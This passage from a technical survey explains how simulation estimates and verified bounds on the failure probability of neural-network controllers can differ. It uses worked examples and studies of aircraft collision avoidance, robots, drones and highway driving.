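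Splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and divides the path to failure into levels. The program runs a batch of simulations, keeps the runs that reach the first level, copies each one several times, and continues the copies towards the next level with fresh randomness. The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of passing each level. If there are six levels and one run in ten passes each, the failure probability is one in a million, but each one-in-ten probability is easy to estimate. The method needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, and works badly if that measure leads the copies towards the wrong part of the state space.

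Sinha and colleagues combine elements of both methods in neural bridge sampling. They start with ordinary scenarios and shift them in stages towards failure, using gradients to find small changes that would make their outcomes worse. A trained network transforms the distributions so that successive stages overlap more, which reduces the error in the estimated ratio between them. Multiplying the ratios gives the failure probability.

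In one experiment, a rocket failed if it landed more than 15 metres from the centre of its pad, and 100 numbers described the gusts of wind. In another, a neural network had to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The network had a formal proof of success from every starting position in a given range when the car began at rest, and the experiment added a small random initial velocity. Sinha and colleagues used 50 million ordinary runs to establish each failure probability. They then gave every method the same much smaller budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator evaluations at most, and repeated each estimate ten times. Taking the square root of the mean squared relative errors they report gives the following typical errors:

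| Task | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car on hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |

For the rocket, achieving the reduction from 105% to 10% with ordinary sampling would take about a hundred times as many runs. On the hill, splitting was worse than ordinary sampling. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the failure region, which made it hard for the samples to spread through it. They could see the problem because they had a reference value from 50 million runs. An engineer who uses splitting to avoid that many runs has no such reference, and should at least check that several independent repetitions, preferably with different settings, agree.

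### Statistical guarantees for trained policies in 2026

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds sampling into training, so that the policy comes with a statistical bound. It trains neural policies for simulated walking robots by evolution, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the better ones. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of them, those scenarios are added to the training set and training resumes. The loop ends when a test finds no failures, and the policy receives a certificate with two parameters, ε and δ, both set to 1%.

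The parameter ε is the largest failure rate the certificate allows, and δ limits how often the test passes a policy that fails more often than that. "99% confidence" therefore describes the test's error rate, not how often the robot falls. With no failures, a certificate needs about ln(1/δ)/ε runs, which is 459 when both parameters are 1%. (Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000.) Reducing δ to 0.01% doubles the number to 917, while reducing ε to 0.01% instead raises it a hundredfold, to about 46,000. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, and a high level can make a weak bound on failure look more impressive than it is.

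Curcio and colleagues certified, with 99% confidence, that their humanoid policy falls or misses its performance target in at most 1% of scenarios. Producing the certificate took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores. They also write that the policy never falls, whatever its initial state, which is a much stronger claim than the certificate supports.

They also tested only the safety of 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, and 6 passed. The other 19 failed at least once in the sampled runs, but this does not show that they fail more than 1% of the time. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet a test of 1,000 runs would still reject it 63% of the time.

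Repeated testing also weakens the certificate, because the proof applies the guarantee of a single test to whichever policy the loop returns, and the loop may test many policies before one passes. If ten candidates were all slightly worse than the limit, and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that one of them would receive a certificate would be 9.6%. Using new scenarios for each test does not remove this effect. Dividing δ among the planned tests would remove it, without requiring many more runs.

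In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use 1,000 sampled runs to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safety violation, with δ set to 0.1%. They fit a strict and a generous boundary around the states that appear safe, and train the policy further on states between the two. For a cart that balances a pole, the lower bound fell from 21% to 10% and the upper bound from 48% to 15%. This change reflects both a better policy and a narrower range, and the bounds alone cannot separate the two effects. The method assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment. This assumption is the one most likely to fail outside the simulator, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial.

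Every interval in this section measures only sampling error, assuming the runs are independent and come from the distribution of interest. It does not account for differences between the simulator and the real machine. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) gives the same kind of certificate to policies for a cart with a pole and for a small four-rotor drone, and gradually enlarges the region of starting states that the certificate covers. The final policies worked on physical hardware, even in the wind of a powerful fan. The two drone policies from the first stage had also passed the test with no failures, for a smaller region of starting states, but neither completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator.

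## Why two correct numbers can still differ

A verifier and a simulator can produce very different numbers for the same controller and environment model. Slack raises the verifier's bound above the true value, and sampling error moves the simulator's estimate up or down. The two numbers may also measure different quantities, for example because the runs they describe start in different states.

These effects add up. Let B be the verified bound and p the true failure probability for the starts, horizon and unsafe set in the proof. Let r be the true failure probability for those in the simulation, and r̂ the estimate of it. Then

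B − r̂ = (B − p) + (p − r) + (r − r̂)

The terms on the right are slack, the difference in the question, and sampling error. Slack is never negative if the proof is sound, but the other two terms can be positive or negative.

Suppose a verifier proves that the vehicle from the earlier sections fails within ten steps with probability at most 20%, whether it starts at Centre or at Edge. An engineer simulates 1,000 runs, starting 90% at Centre and 10% at Edge, and counts 84 failures. The resulting estimate of 8.4% is 11.6 percentage points below the bound. The true failure probability is 8.0% from Centre and 16.5% from Edge, so for the engineer's mixture it is 8.9% (0.9 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 16.5%). Slack in the bound accounts for 3.5 points of the gap, the choice of starts for 7.6 and sampling error for 0.5.

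For a real controller, p and r are unknown, but an engineer can check how the gap changes as each method gets more computing time. More simulation runs reduce sampling error, and finer cells reduce the slack in the verified bound. Any part of the gap that comes from the two methods measuring different quantities will remain.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues compared verified bounds and simulation estimates for neural networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. They modelled the task loosely on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large numeric table. Earlier work had shown that networks could replace the table, using a thousandth of the storage and performing about as well in simulation.

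The state contains the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the number of seconds until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The networks choose among nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to strong climbs and descents. Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 units.

Each step of the model lasts one second. The other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates upwards or downwards at an eighth of gravity or keeps its vertical speed, each with probability 1/3. The pilot's own aircraft responds to the previous advisory, which represents a short delay. After an advisory to manoeuvre, it also accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The model counts one if the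 altitude difference is below 100 feet when the countdown reaches zero. Encounters start with 40 seconds left on the countdown, so the horizon is 40 steps.

Katz and colleagues first studied a simplified version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second, because slack seemed to be greatest at high vertical speeds. They began with the adaptive splitting described earlier, which makes cells small where the network's advice changes. They then also split a cell if one outcome could lead to next cells whose failure bounds differed by more than a threshold. Lowering this threshold produced more cells and a lower bound on the collision probability from the worst start:

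| Splitting method | Cells | Time | Verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisory only | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| Also by next cells, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
| Threshold 0.005, plus further splits by advisory | 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

The networks and the flight model were the same in every row, so the bound's fall from 100% to 2.68% came entirely from reducing slack, nearly all of it transition slack. The run in the final row took four times as long as the one before and lowered the bound by only 0.37 points, possibly because the initial splitting had already removed most of the policy slack. A uniform grid with the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

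The comparison for the full model uses three sets of collision probabilities. The first comes from ordinary model checking of the original lookup table, the second from simulating 1,000 encounters with the networks from each starting point tested, and the third from the verified bound for the networks. The results for the table are not guaranteed upper bounds, because the calculation interpolated between table entries.

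All three methods produced similar dangerous regions, though the verified region was slightly larger. When Katz and colleagues plotted the highest probability among all cells against the time remaining, the verified curve stayed close to the other two and never fell below them. With 40 seconds remaining, the verified bound was 4.73% with both aircraft in level flight, 4.62% with the pilot's own aircraft climbing at 60 feet per second, and 4.37% with both climbing at that speed.

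The verified and simulated results describe the same networks in the same flight model, so the gap between them consists of slack and sampling error. The gap between the verified results and those for the table also includes any real difference between the two controllers. If the true probability from some point is 4%, sampling error can easily put the estimate from a batch of 1,000 encounters anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%. Such a batch can show that a bound of 4.73% is roughly right, but not whether its slack is a tenth of a percentage point or a whole one.

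The highest bound for any start at 40 seconds was 6.05%, in a cell where the intruder is about 660 feet below and both aircraft are descending fast, the upper one about 22 feet per second faster. This bound applies to an encounter that has already begun, from the least favourable start, with a pilot who often moves the wrong way, so it is not a collision rate per flight. Finding the possible advisories in every cell took about 11 minutes on one processor core, but the full model-checking calculation took about ten days on nine cores. Katz and colleagues expect more computing power to lower the bound further.

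### Slack in certificates

A certificate's bound can also change a lot while the system stays the same. In an example from *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), the best bound on the failure probability is 99.4% with a polynomial certificate of degree three, 89.2% with degree six and 61.1% with degree ten. The degree-three bound therefore overstates the failure probability by at least 38 percentage points.

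Slack also varies from state to state. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) compares two kinds of certificate with a million sampled steps from each of several states. From one state, 44.5% of the sampled steps stayed in the safe set, while the first certificate guaranteed only 29.9% and the second 0%. From another state, all the sampled steps stayed safe, and the guarantees were 96.7% and 99.9%, so neither certificate was tighter at both states. With a million samples, the sampling error is at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so the gaps of 14.6 and 44.5 points at the first state are almost entirely slack. Because slack varies this much, the starting state with the highest verified bound on risk is not necessarily the most dangerous one, and the same is true of the 6.05% cell in the aircraft study.

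A better guarantee may partly reflect a safer controller. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports that dividing the safe set into 100 regions instead of 81 raised the guaranteed safety over 50 steps from 70% to 98%, but the method computes a controller along with each certificate. The same problem affects a pendulum comparison in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), where an older method could reliably prove a success probability of 80% but not 90% within half an hour, while the new one proved 99.9999%. An ordinary certificate for that probability has to reach a value of one million in the unsafe states. The new method uses the certificate's logarithm, and the networks it trained had values only between −20 and 75, which are easier to learn. However, its training loop also adjusts the policy,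 so the improvement may come partly from a safer policy and not only from less slack.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, left four trained controllers unchanged and added random noise to their observations. One controlled a pendulum and another a cart that balances a pole. They trained neural certificates to give lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe, and simulated 10,000 episodes from each of 10,000 starting states. The certified bounds enclosed the simulated frequencies. Because there were 100 million episodes in total, sampling error explains almost none of the distance between the bounds and the frequencies.

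To tighten the bounds, Zhi and colleagues included the simulated frequencies in training and penalized certificates whose bounds were far from those frequencies. This improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average and the upper bounds by 31.7%. The proof remains sound because a separate check confirms that the finished certificate satisfies its conditions. But the bounds agree with the simulation partly because of this training, so the agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

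In two of the cases studied, no simulated episode failed, but a search found no ordinary certificate of complete safety. A relaxed certificate, whose conditions cover two steps at a time, then proved both systems safe.

### Worst start and average start

Zhi and colleagues averaged their certified bounds over the 10,000 starts. An average of valid bounds is a valid bound on the average failure probability for those starts, but some of them may be considerably more dangerous than the average. Many verifiers instead bound the failure probability from the worst start in a set. Bacci and Parker define this worst-case value as the smallest number that is at least as large as the failure probability from every start in the set. They also consider how to find all starts with a failure probability below a given limit.

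If the limit is 10%, the vehicle meets it from Centre but not from Edge. When 10% of starts are at Edge, the average failure probability is 8.9%, so a simulation with this mixture of starts would tend to support the claim that the vehicle meets the limit. That claim is correct for the mixture, but 16.5% of the runs that start at Edge fail.

An engineer can search for the worst start by simulating many starts separately, but taking the highest estimate introduces another error, an upward bias. Suppose the failure probability is exactly 3% from each of 100 starts, and the engineer simulates 1,000 runs from each. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 4.4%, by chance. Running a fresh batch from that start and using only the new runs removes the bias. The engineer still learns nothing about untested starts, whereas a verified bound covers every start in its set.

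### Horizon and failure rate

Without a horizon, the vehicle's failure probability is 100%, and many real systems behave the same way. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a system eventually leaves its safe set with probability 1, whatever the controller does. Zhi and colleagues found that their guarantees for an unlimited horizon approached zero as noise increased, so they also computed bounds for finite horizons. Simulated runs have to stop, so their failure frequency can be far below a correct bound on the failure probability over an unlimited horizon.

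Even a one-step difference can change the result. The formula `F<=10 "off"` includes the state after the tenth step. A simulator that checks for failure before each of the ten actions, but not after the last, measures the nine-step probability of 7.2%.

A rate per step differs from a probability per run. If the controller has a failure probability of at most δ in any one step, from every safe state, then its failure probability over H steps is at most

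1 − (1 − δ)^H

The vehicle's highest one-step failure probability is 10%, at Edge, which gives a bound of 65% over ten steps. The true ten-step probability is 8.0% because the vehicle spends most of its time at Centre, where it cannot fail in the next step. The same controller has an average failure rate of about 0.9% per step after the vehicle has been on the road for a while.

Mestres and colleagues used this calculation for a simulated four-legged robot in a narrow corridor. They designed several controllers to stay safe with probability at least 90% at each step, which guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, so the bound on the probability of failure is 88%. They simulated 400 runs with each controller, and far fewer than 88% of the runs failed. The researchers attribute the gap to limited knowledge of the disturbances, to an inequality in the derivation, and to the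 fact that the conditions apply to each state separately and ignore the rest of the run. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5% over 20 steps in this way, a controller would have to keep the probability of failure at each step to at most 0.26%.

Confidence also falls over the course of a run. Two of the methods estimate the disturbances from samples, and the guarantee for each step holds with 99% confidence. Over 20 steps, the combined guarantee holds with only 80% confidence.

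### What counts as a failure

In the aircraft model, a near mid-air collision can happen only when the countdown reaches zero. Suppose the intruder is 150 feet above at that moment and the vertical gap is closing at 90 feet per second. One second later, the gap is 60 feet. If the aircraft are still within 500 feet horizontally, this is a near mid-air collision under the general definition, but the model does not count it. A simulator that tracked horizontal positions and checked the separation continuously would count it. Its estimate could then exceed the verified bound even if neither program contained an error.

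The vehicle's model also records positions only at the end of each step. Suppose that in one out of ten successful corrections at Edge, a wheel briefly crosses the road's boundary before the vehicle returns to Centre. The model records these steps as safe, so the ten-step failure probability from Centre remains 8.0%. If a simulator checks the wheels throughout each step and treats any crossing as a failure, the failure probability at Edge rises from 10% to 19% per step, and the ten-step probability from Centre rises to 14.8%. The simulator's numerical time step can have a similar effect, as a highway example in the next section shows.

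### When the numbers contradict each other

An estimate below an upper bound is the expected result and does not validate the model. Suppose corrections on the real road fail 30% of the time instead of the 10% in the table. The vehicle's ten-step failure probability would be 22.7%, nearly three times the model's value. An engineer who tested the vehicle on that road would still get estimates far below the coarse-cell bound of 56.4%. Tighter bounds make such errors easier to notice.

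An estimate may exceed the bound by chance. If the true failure probability is exactly 5%, about one batch of 1,000 runs in four contains 55 or more failures. To test a bound of 5%, an engineer can assume that the true probability is 5%, the highest value the bound allows. The expected number of failures is then 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9. If 70 runs fail, that is 2.9 standard deviations above the expected number. That many failures or more would occur in about 0.35% of batches, and in fewer if the true probability were below 5%.

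Such a result is strong evidence that something does not match. The two calculations may have used different starts, horizons, definitions of failure, interpretations of the network's output, default actions or environment models. There may also be a software error, or value iteration may have stopped too early and produced a "bound" below the true value. Katz and colleagues mention that they found an error through model checking in how they had generated the networks' policy, which they might otherwise have overlooked.

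If the verifier gives an exact value instead of a bound, an unusually low failure count is as much a sign of a mismatch as an unusually high one. The vehicle's exact failure probability is 8.0%, so 50 failures in 1,000 runs would be 3.5 standard deviations below the expected 80.

Repeated testing causes false alarms here too. If an engineer runs a batch of simulations from each of 200 starts, and the failure probability from each start is exactly 5%, there is a 50% chance that at least one batch contains 70 or more failures. The engineer again has to divide the accepted error probability among the tests, and has to choose the number of runs in advance, as for an ordinary estimate.

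An engineer can test a claimed bound of 5% on the failure probability by betting, and the test stays valid however long it continues. The engineer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each failed run and by 0.968 after each safe run. If the failure probability is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968, which is just under 1, and it is smaller for lower probabilities. By Ville's inequality, if the bound is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. If someone claimed this bound for the vehicle, whose true failure probability is 8.0%, the wealth would reach 20 after roughly 400 runs on average.

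*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to a certificate while the system is running. The monitor checks whether the certificate's value changes as the proof assumes, so it can raise an alarm during a single run, before any failure. In one example, a robot moves towards a target and slips backwards with probability 1/4 at each step. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which should fall on average. Each slip scores +3/4 and each forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right.

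Suppose the robot now climbs a hill where it slips half the time at the steepest point. If the monitor stakes half its wealth on every step, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. Near the steepest point, the wealth grows from 1 to 20 in about 35 steps on average, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is evidence that the certificate's conditions no longer hold, in which case its proof does not apply to this hill. The robot will still reach the target eventually, because everywhere else on the hill it moves forward more often than it slips.

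## What the controller's output means

A neural network outputs numbers, and other software turns them into an action. The rules for this conversion, called the controller semantics, cover how the software selects an action from the network's scores, how it rounds, and what happens between selecting the action and moving the wheels. A verifier and a simulator can load the same weights and still model different controllers, because each applies its own rules.

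The vehicle's 8.0% depends on one such rule. The software always carries out the action with the highest score, and at Edge the network gives "correct" a higher score than "hold".

### Highest score or random draw

Many training methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), produce networks that assign a probability to every action. The last layer gives each action j a score zⱼ, and the softmax function converts the scores:

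P(action j) = e^(zⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

During training, the software chooses each action at random according to these probabilities, so that the controller tries alternatives. After training, the software can keep choosing actions this way or always take the most likely one.

Suppose the vehicle's network gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 and "hold" 0.2 at Edge. If the software takes the highest score, the vehicle always corrects and its ten-step failure probability is 8.0%. If the software draws, one step from Edge has these probabilities:

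- Centre: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Edge: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10
- Off: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

The recursion for Edge becomes

e(k) = 0.72 × c(k−1) + 0.10 × e(k−1) + 0.18

while the one for Centre stays the same. This gives c(2) = 0.018, c(3) = 0.036 and, after seven more rounds, c(10) = 0.153. The same network therefore has a failure probability of 15.3%. If the model checker takes the highest score and the simulator draws, the two numbers will differ by about 7.3 percentage points, however many runs the engineer adds.

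Drawing makes this controller more dangerous, but it can also make a controller safer. The table shows the ten-step failure probability for other networks:

| Probability of "hold" at Edge | Highest score | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.6 | 56.4% | 32.9% |

In the last row, the most likely action is the wrong one, so drawing an action from the controller's output sometimes avoids the error. Predicting the direction of the change requires knowing whether the most likely actions are the safe ones.

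The failure probability also depends on when the software draws. If it draws once at the start of a run and repeats that choice at every visit to Edge, the failure probability is 0.8 × 8.0% + 0.2 × 56.4% = 17.7%. Some training methods randomize similarly, by drawing the policy's parameters instead of its individual actions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses what happens when an engineer switches off either kind of randomness. The analysis assumes a limit on how fast the results can change with the policy's parameters. The vehicle has no such limit under the highest-score rule, because near a probability of 0.5 a tiny change in the weights can move its failure probability from 8.0% to 56.4%.

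*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares the two rules on networks trained with PPO. In Crazy Climber, where a climber dodges falling objects, Storm computed a collision probability of 0 when the controller always took the most likely action and 1 when it sampled from the network's action probabilities. These figures cover runs of any length, so a small chance of a bad move at each step may have made a collision certain. The rule made no difference in the other two games. A chicken crossing a busy road reached the other side with probability 0.7, and an agent evading two obstacles collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84.

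Random draws also make verification slower, because every action with a positive probability can add possible next states to the chain. In the game with two obstacles, the chain grew from 625 to 15,625 states and the computing time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to verify only the most likely action in each state, even if the deployed software draws its actions at random.

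Software libraries give conflicting advice. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends trying PPO policies without random draws during evaluation, since this "frequently leads to better performance", meaning higher reward, which may not reflect safety. A user's forum question, *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, quotes a note in RLlib's settings saying that the best policy may be a random one, in which case an evaluation with exploration switched off would not use it. Two engineers who test the vehicle's network with different libraries could therefore report 8.0% and 15.3% and both be correct.

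### Verified bounds for random policies

With a finite model, a verifier handles random draws by averaging the rows of the table, as above. Continuous states are harder because the action probabilities can vary from point to point within a cell. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method determines which actions are possible in each box. For a softmax policy, every action would be possible, because softmax never gives any action zero probability. A verifier that allowed every possible action at Edge would return 56.4% for the vehicle.

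*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) instead calculates an interval for the probability of each action. For every region of states, an optimization program finds the lowest and highest score each action can have. These scores give limits on the probabilities, since an action is most likely when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible.

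The result is an MDP with intervals of probabilities, and the model checker uses the least favourable values in these intervals at every step. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting failure probability is an upper bound for every starting state in the region.

Suppose the probability of "hold" ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 across the Edge cell but is 0.2 at every point that runs from Centre visit. The verifier must assume 0.3, so it reports a bound of 19.3%. The true value is 15.3%, so the slack is 4 points, compared with 41 points when the verifier leaves the choice completely open.

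To reduce slack, Bacci and Parker split any region where the probability of an action varied by more than a chosen threshold. They tested several thresholds and region shapes on a cruise-control network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The bound on the probability of hitting the car in front within seven steps ranged from 62%, after 29 minutes of computing, to 3.1%, after about two and a half hours. For a bouncing ball that a paddle has to keep in motion, rectangular regions gave a bound of 63%, while octagons gave a bound of 0 in almost the same computing time. These differences are all slack, since the controller and the physics stayed the same. The physics was deterministic, so the only randomness in these models came from the policy.

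Such a bound applies only if the deployed software chooses its actions at random from the network's probabilities. If the network gives "hold" a probability of 0.6 throughout the Edge cell, a bound of 32.9% is correct for random draws. Software that always takes the highest-scoring action would hold every time, with a failure probability of 56.4%. An engineer who turns off random selection after verification, perhaps to make the vehicle more predictable, has to verify the controller again.

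### Ties and rounding

If two actions have equal scores, the software needs a tie rule. For the vehicle, a tie at Edge gives 8.0% if the software prefers "correct", 56.4% if it prefers "hold" and 28.1% if it chooses at random each time. Exact ties are rare when the scores are arbitrary decimals. They are more likely in networks like Gross's, in which a language model writes weights that encode rules about whole numbers. If none of these rules applies in some state, several actions can easily get the same score. A verifier that counts all tied actions as possible gets a bound that holds under any tie rule, but a verifier that computes an exact value has to use the vehicle's tie rule.

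Rounding makes near-ties a wider problem. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The order of operations can therefore change a network's output, and different hardware or optimized software may use a different order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural-network verifiers produce. The common file format ONNX omits many of the implementation details that determine the rounding.

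More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even a verifier with perfect precision analyses an ideal network, while the vehicle runs a different one. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can change between two runs on the same input. An attacker could exploit the difference between the ideal and deployed networks by designing a network that behaves well in verification but badly on particular hardware.

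Without an attacker, rounding matters mainly in states where the two highest scores are almost equal, and it can change the choice in either direction. If rounding changed "correct" to "hold" in a random 10% of the vehicle's visits to Edge, the failure probability would rise from 8.0% to 11.6%. A simulation would include this effect if run on the deployed hardware, but might not if run on a different processor.

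Rounding can be much coarser when a network outputs a continuous quantity, such as an acceleration, and the machinery accepts only a few values. The driving simulator highway-env has a setting that uses evenly spaced accelerations. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Actions* lists a default of three values per axis and a range from −5 to 5 m/s², so the choices are −5, 0 and 5. If software rounds the network's output to the nearest choice, −2.6 becomes full braking and −2.4 becomes no braking. Coarse rounding can therefore increase or reduce the failure probability. A verifier can stay sound by treating every acceleration within 2.5 m/s² of the network's output as possible, but this makes its bound considerably looser.

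### Between the choice and the wheels

In many machines, the network sets a target and a simpler controller tracks it. In another highway-env setting, for example, the network raises or lowers a target speed, and a low-level controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference between the target and the current speed. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* gives this controller a characteristic time of 0.6 seconds. If a car is driving at its target speed of 20 m/s and the network lowers the target to 15 m/s, the car first brakes at about 5/0.6 = 8.3 m/s², and the braking fades to about 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

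A verifier that models "slower" as constant braking of 5 m/s² would underestimate the braking at first and overestimate it later. It could therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure probability, depending on whether the danger comes from the first half-second or the rest of the manoeuvre.

A vehicle also needs time to measure its position, run the network and turn the wheels. Suppose each action takes effect one step late, so the vehicle carries out the action that the network chose for the previous state. A vehicle that has just drifted to Edge will then hold, because the network chose "hold" while the vehicle was still at Centre. Assume that each run starts with "hold" pending, and that a late correction at Centre has the same effect as holding. The recursion now needs two values for Edge, a(k) for a vehicle that has just arrived and b(k) for one that has already spent a step there:

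c(k) = 0.9 × c(k−1) + 0.1 × a(k−1)

a(k) = 0.5 × b(k−1) + 0.5

b(k) = 0.9 × c(k−1) + 0.1

Delay raises the ten-step failure probability from 8.0% to 37.2% when the system starts in Centre. If the simulator includes the delay and the verified model does not, the simulation estimate can be far above the verified bound even if the bound's proof is correct.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) treats delay as a game in which the player must commit to actions several steps in advance. A player who can guarantee safety from a state under a long delay can also do so under a shorter one, so delay can shrink but not enlarge the set of states from which some controller can guarantee safety. That result is about the best possible controller, and a particular trained network might by luck do better with late actions, but there is no reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues avoided the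 mismatch by building the pilot's delay into their aircraft model.

### Memory and simplified copies

Suppose the vehicle's controller is a recurrent network, whose memory lets it choose "correct" on its first visit to Edge in each run and "hold" on every later visit. A program that builds the Markov chain by querying the network once in each state, with an empty memory, would record only "correct" at Edge. It would report a ten-step failure probability of 8.0%, but the true value is 19.8%. With other networks, the program could overestimate the probability instead. A simulator handles the memory correctly as long as it passes the memory from step to step and clears it between runs.

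A verifier can include the memory in the state, but a recurrent network's memory usually consists of many continuous numbers. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) replaces the network with a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory states, then verifies this controller and uses the result to improve either it or the original network. The method cannot succeed in every case, because finding a policy that meets a given specification is undecidable in general when the controller cannot observe the full state (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

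The bound then applies to the extracted controller. Likewise, a bound verified for a decision tree that imitates a network applies to the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which fits such a tree to a trained network's decisions. If the tree controls the machine, the bound applies directly. If the network stays in control, the bound's reliability depends on how closely the tree matches the network.

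Developers often measure this by how frequently the two agree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 recorded decisions and measures their agreement with the network on another 20,000. Two controllers can agree on most decisions and still differ greatly in safety. A copy of the vehicle's controller that always holds would agree with the original on about 92% of decisions, because the vehicle spends most of its time at Centre, but its failure probability would be 56.4%, compared with 8.0% for the original. If the two were swapped, the verified copy would look much safer than the network it imitates.

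Agreement does give a guarantee if it is high enough. Two controllers that face the same random events follow the same path until they first choose differently. Their failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the probability that they disagree at least once in a run, which is at most the expected number of disagreements per run. If a run has 100 decisions, the controllers have to agree on at least 99.99% of decisions to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point. The agreement rate has to be measured over complete runs of one of the controllers, and it has its own sampling error.

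An exact copy of the network avoids the problem. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts certain networks into trees that give the same output for every input, apart from rounding differences, so engineers can verify the tree and deploy the network.

The vehicle's failure probability has ranged from 8.0% to 56.4% with these choices. The upper figure is the bound that allows either action at Edge, so it covers every rule that ends in one of those two actions, even with delay or memory. A change in what the controller's output means can therefore make an exact value wrong while a loose bound remains valid. The bound does not cover a rule that changes the meaning of "correct".

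### A brake that can accelerate

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reports such a difference in the ABZ 2025 case study, a public challenge. The organizers provided a written specification for an autonomous car on a highway, a configuration of the highway-env simulator and several trained networks. Each network could output a command to brake, keep the current speed or accelerate. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates.

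Prebet and colleagues had built their proof on the specification. They considered two cars in one lane, and the proof for a car behind another requires enough room for both to stop. Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, and x′ and v′ those of the car in front. Let b be the weakest braking that the controlled car can always achieve, B the strongest braking of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The requirement is

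x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B)

For example, if both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with b = 4 and B = 5 m/s², the controlled car needs 50 metres to stop and the other needs 40, so their positions must be more than 10 metres plus the length of a car apart. To keep its speed or accelerate, the controlled car also needs room for the distance it will cover before its next decision. If it decides at least once a second, keeping its speed requires another 20 metres.

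The theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed that a controller that follows these rules never causes a collision, whatever the car in front does within its physical limits and however long the trip lasts. The study does not compute a probability, but its proof implies that a network that passes has a failure probability of 0 in this model for any horizon. The method gives no bound for a network that does not pass.

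The proof did not apply to the networks the organizers had supplied, because "brake" had a different meaning in them. Prebet and colleagues therefore switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network. This setting takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but it is easy to enter a list of actions instead, and the program then spaces the actions between the first two numbers. With the list −5, 0, 5, the three actions would be −5, −2.5 and 0, and the car could never accelerate.

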